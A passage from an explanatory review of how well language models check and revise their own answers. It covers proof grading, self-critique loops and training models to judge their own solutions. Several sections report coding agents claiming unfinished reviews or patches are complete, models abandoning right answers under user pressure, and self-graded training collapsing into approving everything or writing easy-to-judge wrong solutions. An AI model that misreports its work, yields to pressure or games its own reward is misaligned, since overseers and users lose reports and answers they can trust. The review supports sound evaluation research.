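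The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate on the same questions, and its answers agreed with each other less often. When agreement reached 80%, it was wrong 36% of the time. Ding found a similar pattern in a small test of Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 questions and was wrong on 36% of those, while the less consistent Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20%.

GPT-4.1 also repeated many of its errors when the prompt changed. On 28% of the GPQA questions, it was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, even though they wrote their own prompts. Ding acknowledges that some of these may be faults in the answer key. Part of the agreement also came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 kept choosing the same answer text on only 56% of the questions tested, and mini on 35%. The main results don't include models trained to reason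 at length, so the 48% figure shouldn't be applied to the leading systems of late 2026.

A model's tendency to favour a particular false answer can explain most of the agreement on it across 50 separate samples. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, simulated drawing each sample independently from the model's usual mix of answers to that question. This reproduced 81 to 93% of GPT-4.1's agreement on wrong GPQA answers, and nearly all of it for five open models. Taking more samples therefore measures the model's bias more precisely, but doesn't test whether the favoured answer is true.

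Checking with a different model can help because its biases differ, but the two models sometimes make the same error. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Llama is the larger model, though, and probably knew many of the answers. Ding looked only at questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, and the two models chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14. Their general preferences among the answer letters alone would produce a match about 38% of the time.

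### Misconceptions and invented references

Widespread misconceptions are the clearest candidates for false answers that self-checking lets through, because a model that has learned one can give it a high probability both when answering and when checking. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that the popular falsehoods behind TruthfulQA's questions appear frequently in training data. Examples in *Judging by the Cover* (2026) include the beliefs that ostriches bury their heads in sand and that carrots dramatically improve night vision.

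The measurements support this only weakly, since studies disagree about whether P(True) does better or worse than the answer likelihood on TruthfulQA. *HalluLens* warns that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or out of date, so a model may lose points for being right. A model can also identify the true answer from its wording, since the true answer to a question about a myth is often a denial. *Judging by the Cover* therefore rewrites false answers so that they also include negations and hedges.

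Models also invent references whose parts look right but which match no real publication. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes how models pair a real journal with a title it never published, or combine surnames from the right field into a team that never wrote together. People miss these references too. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers in which the share with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

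A model that invents a reference often gives different details when asked about it again. Agrawal, Suzgun and Mackey (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, asked models separate questions about the references they had produced. The models, including GPT-4, often gave inconsistent author lists for invented works but often recalled accurately who wrote real ones. Rereading the invented references would probably not have revealed the problem, since nothing in them looks wrong.

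An answer can be plausible to a reader without being probable under the model. A popular myth is often both, so the model is likely to repeat it when sampled again, and resampling won't expose it. An invented reference is also plausible to a reader, but the model may spread its probability over many equally plausible alternatives, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. Resampling can expose this kind of error because the answers differ.

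High token probability can also mislead because it depends on the text the model has already written. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per GPQA question from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which reasoned in writing before choosing a letter. Even in the typical sample that disagreed with the most common answer, the model favored its chosen letter over the next most likely one by odds of more than 700 million to one. For any given question, right and wrong samples had extreme odds about equally often. By the time the model wrote the letter, its reasoning had settled the choice, so the probability mostly measured whether the letter matched the reasoning.

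### Proofs with a gap

A proof can reach a true conclusion through invalid reasoning, and checking only the conclusion will miss the error. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin et al., 2025) lists the common faults: assuming the thing to be proved, testing a few small cases instead of proving the general one, adding assumptions, and citing false theorems that sound right.

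*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' grades with human ones. Eleven reasoning models attempted each of the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad four times. Former olympiad contestants graded the proofs, with 42 points available across the six problems. Three of the models then graded all the proofs, including their own.

| Judge | Own proofs, human grade | Own proofs, judge's grade | All 11 models, judge's average |
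|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 9.4 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 18.7 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 17.5 |

Human graders' scores averaged 4.6 across all 11 models. The judges inflated their own grades by 8 to 19 points, even though they had a marking scheme and a verified solution, which an ordinary self-check lacks. For o3-mini and Claude 3.7, most of the inflation was general leniency, since they graded all the models about as generously. o4-mini's grades were much closer to the human graders' overall, but it still doubled its own score. The solvers were similarly overconfident without being asked to grade anything, almost always claiming to have solved the problem. Petrov and colleagues note two exceptions, both attempts by o3.

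*QEDBENCH* (2026), a larger test with more than 1,300 university-level proofs, also suggests that models are generally lenient graders. After controlling for the quality of the proof and the strictness of the judge, it finds that Claude models don't favour their own family and Gemini models favour theirs only slightly. That favouritism is small compared with the general inflation of grades.

When models are lenient towards proofs, they often accept a claim that has only partial support. In one solution from *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated that an equation held for all inputs but showed it for only one. The open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap. In another solution, Claude Sonnet 4 split an argument into cases and left one out, and Seed-OSS-36B accepted that too. An omission like this is hard to catch by reading because every sentence in the proof may be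 true.

The wording of the prompt strongly affects how many wrong answers get through. Mahdavi and colleagues had an open Qwen3 model judge 204 competition proofs. With a general-purpose prompt, the model accepted 99.9% of the right proofs, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were right. With a prompt written for checking proofs, it accepted about one-seventh as many wrong proofs but rejected 13% of the right ones.

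A judge can also score well on such a test without following the argument. On another set of proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues tried a rule that ignores the mathematics. It calls a proof right only if the problem doesn't mention a triangle and the text contains three hyphens in a row. The rule was 65% accurate, better than GPT-4.1, because models often fail at geometry and the stronger solvers happened to separate their paragraphs with hyphens.

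*Proof or Bluff?* covers models from early 2025. Later models are better at both proving and checking, but still fall short of experts at grading. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in 48 olympiad solutions and tested 20 models. Two human experts agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with the human grades. The experts gave identical grades on only 58% of the solutions, though they were within one point of each other on 85%.

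### Agents that report unfinished work as done

Coding agents make a similar mistake. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult repair tasks. Another copy of the same model then inspected each patch and estimated the chance that it worked. The reviewer could read the code but not run it.

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
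|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The estimates were far too high and barely separated working patches from failing ones. Copies that saw only the task, before any patch existed, did slightly better, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64. The differences are too small to be sure of, but they suggest that a tidy patch can distract the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. On a task to change a web browser's dark mode, the copy that hadn't seen a patch gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, a setting whose exact name it couldn't confirm. The patch failed, although the reviewer had found its logic sound and given it an 82% chance.

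Running the code helps only if the test covers what the user wanted. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that worked in business software and almost always reported success. A misspelled field name produced an error message, but a poor business decision or a breach of policy did not, so the agent treated a task as complete if its code ran. An agent that writes its own test can also build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the test. The test then passes and appears to be independent evidence that the code is correct.

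Some false reports contradict the agent's own records. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent failed to open every file, even though reading one distinctive line counted as opening a file. In 53% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have covered everything, and in another 28% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

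False reports are also common in ordinary use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. The share with a false claim may be lower, because an unsupported claim can turn out to be true. In a separate set of claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent said that its change would create some missing database tables. It had added the code, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. Until the user challenged the claim, the agent did not find that its code discarded every command it was supposed to run.

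Admissions of failure are more trustworthy than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with records of their work and found nine reports that the records contradicted, all of which claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

A second look at the records can catch many of these claims. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records of the work behind them, and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It scored about 80% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. It scored 93% with a more detailed procedure that listed the kinds of false claim to look for, though the researchers both designed that procedure and labelled the reports, which may have raised its score. Even the simple question worked far better than giving reviewers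 only a patch to read, probably because a record of which commands ran can show whether a test took place, but it's often impossible to tell from a patch alone whether it works.

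## Does critiquing and revising an answer improve it?

Critiquing and revising an answer has improved writing and some code, but it has often made chat models less accurate on problems with one right answer. The models missed many of their own errors and changed some right answers to wrong ones. Models trained to reason at length revise as they solve a problem. Most evidence shows a small net gain from this, though one 2026 study found that it spoiled more answers than it fixed.

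### The loop and its arithmetic

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) described a simple form of the critique-and-revise loop. A program prompts the same model for an answer, then for feedback on that answer, and then for a better answer based on the feedback. It repeats the last two steps until the feedback contains a stop signal or the loop reaches a limit, which was four rounds in the paper's tests. The prompt includes the earlier drafts and feedback so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes.

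In one of the paper's examples, the first draft of a program adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The feedback is that this is slow and that N(N + 1)/2 gives the total directly, and the revised program uses the formula.

Whether a round of revision raises accuracy depends on three numbers. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that the round repairs, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Then:

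accuracy after the round = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

A round of critique and revision improves accuracy only if (1 − a)·r > a·s, where a is the initial accuracy, r is the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and s is the share of right answers it makes wrong. At an initial accuracy of 80%, there are four right answers for every wrong one, so r has to be more than four times s. In the two invented cases below, the model starts with 80 right answers out of 100 and corrects 30% of the wrong ones.

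| | Spoils 5% of right answers | Spoils 10% of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers repaired | 6 | 6 |
| Right answers spoiled | 4 | 8 |
| Right after one round | 82 | 78 |

In the second case, the model is three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong, but accuracy still falls.

If both rates stay the same in every round, accuracy moves towards r / (r + s) wherever it started, which is about 86% in the first case and 75% in the second. A model that starts above this level loses accuracy by revising. In practice, the rates probably get worse from round to round, because the model repairs the easiest errors first.

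If the model revises only the answers that its own check rejects, the check's error rates limit how much revision can help or harm. Wrong answers that the check accepts are never revised, and the only right answers that revision can make wrong are those the check mistakenly rejects.

### Early gains and the objections to them

Madaan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks, and revision helped most on open-ended ones. Judges preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue responses to its first drafts by 74.6% to 25.4%. The share of programs that GPT-4 sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0% with revision. The reported average improvement was about 20 percentage points, but this combines success rates with preferences, which are hard to compare because a three-to-one preference doesn't show how much better the revised responses were.

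Critiquing and revising answers hardly improved accuracy on school maths problems. GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1% and ChatGPT from 74.8% to 75.0%. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its solutions, though about 25% were wrong, so it flagged at most about a quarter of its errors. Accuracy rose by more than five percentage points when an outside source indicated which answers were wrong.

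In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that other reported gains in reasoning depended on similar outside help. Earlier experiments by other teams had used the true answer to decide when to stop revising. Huang and colleagues repeated the loop with and without the true answers on school maths (GSM8K), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). The table shows accuracy, and the rows without labels (the true answers) give the result after two rounds.

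| | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first answer | 75.9% | 75.8% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3.5, revised with true labels | 84.3% | 89.7% | 29.0% |
| GPT-3.5, revised without labels | 74.7% | 41.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, first answer | 95.5% | 82.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4, revised with true labels | 97.5% | 85.5% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4, revised without labels | 89.0% | 80.0% | 43.0% |

When true labels determine which answers get revised, the loop never changes a right answer, so s is zero and every repair raises accuracy. Even random guessing would look like self-correction. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a program that guessed among the four untried ones would fix half of the errors within two attempts, on average. For GPT-3.5, that would raise accuracy by about 12 points, close to the 14 it actually gained.

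Without labels, accuracy fell in all six cases. Some of the drops are small, and GPT-4 answered only 100 or 200 questions per test, but GPT-3.5's drop on CommonsenseQA is far too large to be chance. GPT-3.5's instruction to find problems with its answer may have contributed, because it implies that there are some. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 2's accuracy on the same test fell from 64.0% to 36.5% with a neutral prompt, which stated that its answer could be correct or incorrect. GPT-4 Turbo lost only one point with the same neutral prompt.

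Huang and colleagues also found that some of the gains in *Self-Refine* came from an incomplete first prompt. One task was to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly say to use all of them, while the feedback prompt asked which were missing. When they reran the original method, revision raised the share of concepts included from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the first prompt clearly asked for all the concepts, the model included 81.8% of them in a single call, and revision then lowered this to 75.1%.

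Their last objection was that majority voting is more accurate for the same number of responses. They compared it on the GSM8K problems with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's answers. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. With six responses, the debate reached 83.2% and voting reached 85.3%. With nine, the debate reached 83.0% and voting reached 88.2%. They didn't run this comparison for a single model revising its own work, but voting was very probably the better use of calls there too. The revision loop used five calls to a slightly different version of GPT-3.5 and ended at 74.7%, while a vote of only three answers reached 82.5%.

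### Three puzzles with exact checkers

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) uses problems whose answers a program can check perfectly. In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it has to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour, using as few colours as possible. In Blocksworld, it has to plan a series of legal moves to rearrange blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names of the actions and objects disguised.

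The researchers asked GPT-4 for a solution, then asked it in a separate query to check that solution. If GPT-4 accepted the solution, the loop stopped. If not, its critique went into the next prompt along with all the earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers also ran the loop with an exact program as the checker, which reported the first error it found. The first three columns of figures show the share of 100 problems solved in each domain. The last two come from separate tests of GPT-4 as a checker.

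| | First guess | GPT-4 checks | Program checks | Right solutions GPT-4 rejected | Wrong solutions GPT-4 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 21% | 10% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 96% | 7% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 15% | 19% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 97% | 0.5% |

Self-critique produced fewer correct answers than the first guess in three of the four domains, though in the Game of 24 the difference was only two problems. The clearest failure was in graph colouring, where GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct solution and usually replaced it with a wrong one.

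GPT-4 based many of these rejections on invented faults, typically a nonexistent link between two points of the same colour. When it checked 100 correct colourings, 72 of its critiques contained an invented link, and others got the colour of a point wrong. Such a critique does more harm than a plain rejection, because it directs the next attempt at a fault that doesn't exist.

False acceptance was probably the bigger problem in the Game of 24. The 10% in the table comes mostly from wrong expressions that a program generated. GPT-4 judged its own expressions correctly only 71% of the time, compared with 83 to 96% for the program's wrong or random ones. Even if it accepted only 20% of its own wrong expressions, it would accept at least one in 15 wrong attempts about 96% of the time.

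An experiment in the paper's appendix supports this explanation. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step before its verdict, it accepted only 0.2% of the wrong expressions, and the self-critique loop solved 32% of the problems instead of 3%. This was close to the 38% solved with an exact checker, although the longer checks used 17 times as many output tokens. On graph colouring, the loop solved none of the problems even with step-by-step checking. The results therefore show only that self-critique fails on puzzles when the check is poor, not that it must fail.

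With an exact checker, GPT-4 improved in every domain. In three domains, telling it only that an answer was wrong worked about as well as naming the error. In Blocksworld, however, GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems with only that message and 87% when the checker named the first error. Stechly and colleagues report that the amount of explanation hardly mattered, but that does not hold for Blocksworld.

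Much of the remaining benefit came from having more attempts. The researchers also repeated the original prompt up to 15 times, with no critique or record of earlier attempts, until the program accepted a solution. This solved 28% of the Game of 24 problems, 40% of the colouring problems, 68% of the Blocksworld problems and 9% of the disguised Blocksworld problems. They conclude that a language model is best used to propose ideas for an outside checker to select from.

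### Finding a mistake and fixing it

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested separately whether models can find their mistakes and whether they can fix them. Google's PaLM 2 wrote step-by-step solutions to five kinds of task, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each solution, except in one task, where a program did most of the marking. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, found the first mistake, or correctly said there was none, 52.9% of the time. PaLM 2 was right about its own solutions at most 24.7% of the time.

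To test whether a mistake could be fixed once its location was marked, the researchers had a program cut the solution off just before the mistake. PaLM 2 then rewrote that step at a higher temperature, with up to eight tries to get a different version, and continued to the end. This corrected 18 to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, and made 0 to 11% of the right ones wrong. (A solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer.) Restarting from a random step corrected only 5 to 22% of the wrong answers and made 7 to 16% of the right ones wrong.

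PaLM 2 could often get a step right on a second attempt, but it couldn't tell which step was wrong. However, the method didn't test whether the model could use a critique, because the model wasn't told that there had been a mistake.

On shuffled objects, the method repaired 43.9% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones, so whether it helps depends on the starting accuracy. Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model starting at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one starting at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The break-even point is r / (r + s), where r is the repair rate and s is the spoiling rate, or about 87%. This estimate is rough because the spoiling rate is based on only 45 right answers, three of which were spoiled.

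The researchers also simulated less reliable ways of finding the mistake. On most tasks, the improvement on wrong answers exceeded the damage to right ones once the mistake was located correctly 60 to 70% of the time. None of the five models located mistakes that accurately overall.

### Revision inside long reasoning

Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length now reflect on and revise their answers without a separate prompt. In the study by Kang and colleagues described earlier, these reflections mostly confirmed the first answer, and typically fewer than 2% of them changed a wrong answer to a right one.

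The 2% figure is compatible with a large drop in errors because it is a share of all reflections, including the many that follow a right answer and have nothing to repair. Kang and colleagues count everything between one candidate answer and the next as one reflection. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, for example, Qwen3-8B's first candidate was right 92.2% of the time and its final answer 97.4%, so the number of wrong answers fell by two-thirds, from 39 to 13. But the model stated nearly seven candidates per problem, which makes about 2,970 reflections, so those 26 net repairs are less than 1% of the total.

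Some of these repairs may not be real, because another language model picked out the candidate answers and could have labeled an intermediate result as a first answer. A later change to the right answer would then look like a repair. Human reviewers judged about 94% of that model's choices correct. The gain also varied between tests, and on problems from the 2024 AIME competition, Qwen3-8B improved only from 81.7% to 82.1%.

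Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning, and found that the training mainly improved their first answers. Better first answers raised accuracy by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger one, while reflection added only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *FoE*. They compared the first solution in a model's reasoning with later ones, using five open models on AIME problems and graduate-level science questions. For every model on both sets of questions, a later solution replaced a right answer with a wrong one more often than the reverse. For Qwen3-8B on AIME problems, the rates were 15.5% and 5.4%. These percentages exclude cases where the first and later solutions were both right, so they greatly overstate how often models change a right answer to a wrong one.

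That omission can't explain why revision did more harm than good, when Kang and colleagues found a net gain for the same model on problems from the same competition. The results may differ because Jiang and colleagues seem to judge the later solutions, while Kang and colleagues judge the final answer. A model can explore a wrong alternative and then return to its first answer.

In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues inserted a message into Qwen3-8B's reasoning to tell the model that the reasoning contained an error. During the first solution, the model corrected the error 67.1% of the time. During later solutions, it made only a superficial change in 64.2% of cases and no change in 31.1%. So a model may stop responding to criticism once it has built further reasoning on a mistake.

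Whether revision helps also depends on the kind of error. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors over three rounds, while a DeepSeek model corrected 20% in the first round and then stopped improving. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. The paper suggests that stronger models make fewer errors, but that a larger share of them lie in how the model set up the problem, which rechecking seldom fixes. This agrees with the earlier evidence that strong models' remaining errors are hard to detect. However, correction rates don't show how many right answers the models changed to wrong ones.

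*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that on HotpotQA questions of medium difficulty, reflection helped when most or all of a model's sampled answers were wrong, and often hurt when half or more were right. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a model that gets a question wrong every time cannot do worse by changing its answer. The pattern still suggests that revising every answer is wasteful. But sorting questions this way requires knowing the true answers, and agreement among samples is an unreliable substitute. *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026) similarly found mixed results, with reflection correcting some errors but preserving others and introducing new ones.

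### When the user asks "Are you sure?"

A model may also change its answer because a user seems to doubt it. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models 200 maths and reasoning questions, each with one right answer. After each answer, whether right or wrong, they replied "Are you sure?" in one conversation and "You are wrong!" in another. The table shows how many changes were justified (from wrong to right) and how many were unjustified (from right to wrong).

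| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?" justified / unjustified | "You are wrong!" justified / unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 7 / 2 | 11 / 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 6 / 72 | 11 / 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 10 / 9 | 11 / 93 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 12 / 6 | 18 / 14 |

When asked "Are you sure?", Gemini 3 Pro corrected 23% of its wrong answers and made about 1% of its right ones wrong, so its accuracy rose. GPT-5.2 corrected 9% of its wrong answers but made 54% of its right ones wrong, which cut its right answers from 133 to 67. The question had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model abandoned 71% of its right answers when told that it was wrong.

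Neither reply contains any information about the problem, yet the wording mattered. GPT-5.2 changed more than twice as many right answers to wrong ones after the question as after the contradiction, and Claude changed ten times as many after the contradiction as after the question. The wording should have made little difference if the models had only rechecked their work. The difference points to social pressure, where the model changes its answer because the user doubts it, without having found a fault. Saadat and Nemzer suggest that post-training encourages this, because people sometimes rate an agreeable wrong answer above a right one.

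After being contradicted, Claude corrected only 11 of its 69 wrong answers and changed 93 of its 131 right answers to wrong ones. A model that could judge its own work well would give up its wrong answers much more readily than its right ones. Some deference to an objection can still be reasonable, since a real user who says "You are wrong!" often has a reason.

The test can't show how much of the change came from pressure, because it didn't include a neutral request to check the answer again. Answers were scored only as right or wrong, so a reply that expressed doubt without restating the answer may have counted as wrong, which could have inflated GPT-5.2's losses. All four models are older than the leading systems of late 2026.

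Pressure may also explain some of the early failures of self-correction. Before GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell sharply, it was told to find problems with its answer, which is more like a user's objection than a neutral request to check the answer. A test that uses such a prompt measures how readily the model backs down as well as how well it finds errors.

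## Can a model be trained to judge its own solutions?

Training can make a model better at judging its own solutions in mathematics, where an answer key or expert graders can show which solutions are correct. Published accuracy figures often exaggerate the improvement, because a model can score well just by learning whether most of its answers are right. There is much less evidence outside mathematics. A model that trains on its own grades can also become more lenient instead of more accurate.

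### The basic recipe

The usual training method needs problems with known answers. A program has the model write several solutions to each problem and labels each one right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the known answer. It then shows the model a problem and one of these solutions, and asks for a written check that ends in a verdict. The model gets a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. The known answers are needed only during training, so the trained model can then check solutions to problems without them.

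Many of these studies use a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

advantage of response i = (rᵢ − mean reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If five of eight verdicts on a solution match the label, those five get an advantage of about 0.77 and the other three get about −1.29. If all eight verdicts agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that solution.

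### Learning the same verdict for everything

If 90% of the sampled solutions are right, a model trained to judge them can earn 90% of the possible reward by always answering "correct". When most solutions are wrong, as on hard problems early in training, always answering "incorrect" works just as well. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) prevent this shortcut by putting equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in each training batch. They also discard problems that the model got wrong every time.

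Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, adjust the rewards instead. The reward for accepting a correct solution is twice the fraction of the model's solutions to that problem that are wrong, and the reward for rejecting a wrong solution is twice the fraction that are correct. If seven of eight solutions are correct, accepting each of those seven earns 0.25 and rejecting the wrong one earns 1.75. Accepting all eight then earns 1.75 in total, the same as rejecting all eight, while judging every solution correctly earns 3.5.

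As published, though, this rule probably works mostly as a filter. All the verdicts in a GRPO group are about the same solution, so they share the same weight, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. The weight makes a clear difference only when it is zero, which happens when the model's solutions to a problem are all right or all wrong, and those problems then drop out of the verification training.

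Giving every solution the same verdict can also inflate a model's test scores. In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to solve maths problems and check their own solutions. The table shows results for the largest model. The last column shows the score from always giving whichever verdict works better on that test.

| Test | Problems solved | Verdicts right, trained only to solve | Verdicts right, trained on both | Best constant verdict |
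|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 74.8% | 75.9% | 83.8% | 74.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 55.9% | 56.5% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 36.7% | 41.6% | 65.9% | 63.3% |
| Minerva Math | 34.6% | 37.3% | 48.6% | 65.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.5% | 21.7% | 75.0% | 87.5% |

The model trained only to solve problems judged its solutions correctly roughly as often as the solutions were correct, which suggests that it approved nearly all of them. Training on both solving and judging clearly changed this. On the two easier tests, the model's verdicts became much more accurate than giving the same verdict every time. On the other three, they were about as accurate as rejecting every solution, or less accurate.

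For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average verdict accuracy rose from 26.8% to 74.5%, but a model that rejected every solution would have scored about 76%. That 76% is slightly too high, because the model also had to distinguish wrong answers from answers in the wrong format. The study doesn't report balanced accuracy, which would have shown how much the models had learned.

The results of Zhang and colleagues need the same adjustment. Their 7-billion-parameter model judged 87.2% of its MATH-500 solutions correctly, up from 73.2% before training, but accepting every solution would have scored about 84%. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model judged 56.7% of its AIME 2024 solutions correctly, about what it would have scored by rejecting them all.

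### Training on out-of-date errors

A judge learns to catch the errors in its training data, but the solver's errors change as it improves. Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the model's current solutions with solutions collected earlier from a separately trained model. The resulting model solved problems about as well but judged its own solutions much less accurately.

Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only solutions from the last 60 training steps. Shortening the window to 20 steps made training less stable, and lengthening it made the verdicts less accurate late in training.

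They argue that a separate judge has the same problem. One outside judge's scores correlated with correctness at 0.45 on solutions from a Llama model and 0.42 on those from a standard Qwen model, but only 0.375 on those from their own trained model. The drop may be partly due to the trained model's high accuracy, because a correlation tends to shrink when nearly all the answers are right.

### Raising the grade instead of the work

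An answer key stays the same however the model changes. If the model's own verdict is the reward, the same weights produce both the answer and its grade. Let ρ(y) be the grade the model gives its answer y, and π(y) the probability of producing that answer. The average grade is then Σ π(y)ρ(y), and a small change in the weights changes it by:

Σ ρ(y) × (change in π(y)) + Σ π(y) × (change in ρ(y))

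The first sum grows when the model becomes more likely to write answers it already grades highly. The second grows when the model gives higher grades to the answers it already writes. Training on this average rewards both changes equally, but only the first can improve the answers.

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere to follow written instructions while it graded its own responses, without safeguards. Its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 training steps. The researchers call this "always-yes collapse" because the model approves almost every response.

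Training a model to judge its own solutions could also make those solutions worse. *V₁* (2026) trains one model to solve problems and compare pairs of its own solutions, rewarding its judgments when they match the true labels. The paper warns that if both solutions in a pair can be wrong, the model may start writing empty or obviously wrong solutions, because these are easy to judge and so earn the verification reward.

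### Solving and judging in one training run

Training a model to judge solutions as well as produce them has had a small and inconsistent effect on how well it solves problems. Liu and colleagues found that it raised their models' average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points compared with training only to solve. Zhang and colleagues found an average gain across five tests of 0.7 points for their larger model and 3.7 for their smaller one. Chen and colleagues mixed the two tasks in every training step on three other models, and found a gain of 0.9 points for one, no change for another, and a loss of 1.7 points for the third.

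The trained verdicts can also help to choose among several samples. Zhang and colleagues add the model's verdicts to a majority vote:

score of an answer = sum of (1 + α × s) over the samples that give that answer

Here, s is the model's P(True) for the sample, with "Yes" in place of "True", and α sets how much weight s gets. With 16 samples per problem, the smaller model's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 57.7%, compared with 52.0% for a plain vote. The larger model's accuracy rose from 23.7% to 26.7% on the same test, but fell from 21.7% to 19.0% on AIME 2025.

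The smaller model's gain is surprising because its α was only 0.1, so a vote could count for at most 1.1. That is enough to break a tie between answers but, with 16 samples, never enough to overturn a one-vote lead. Unless the gain came from differences between runs, it must have come from ties, which are common when a model's answers to a hard problem are widely scattered. Ties would also explain how the verdicts could help even though they were no more accurate than rejecting everything, since breaking a tie only requires ranking the tied answers.

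Checking solutions in separate responses slows training. If a model writes eight solutions to each problem and checks each one once, it generates 16 responses instead of eight. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) has the model write its solution and verdict in a single response, with one reward for both.

| Solution | Verdict on it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.5 |
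| Wrong | Right | 0.25 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

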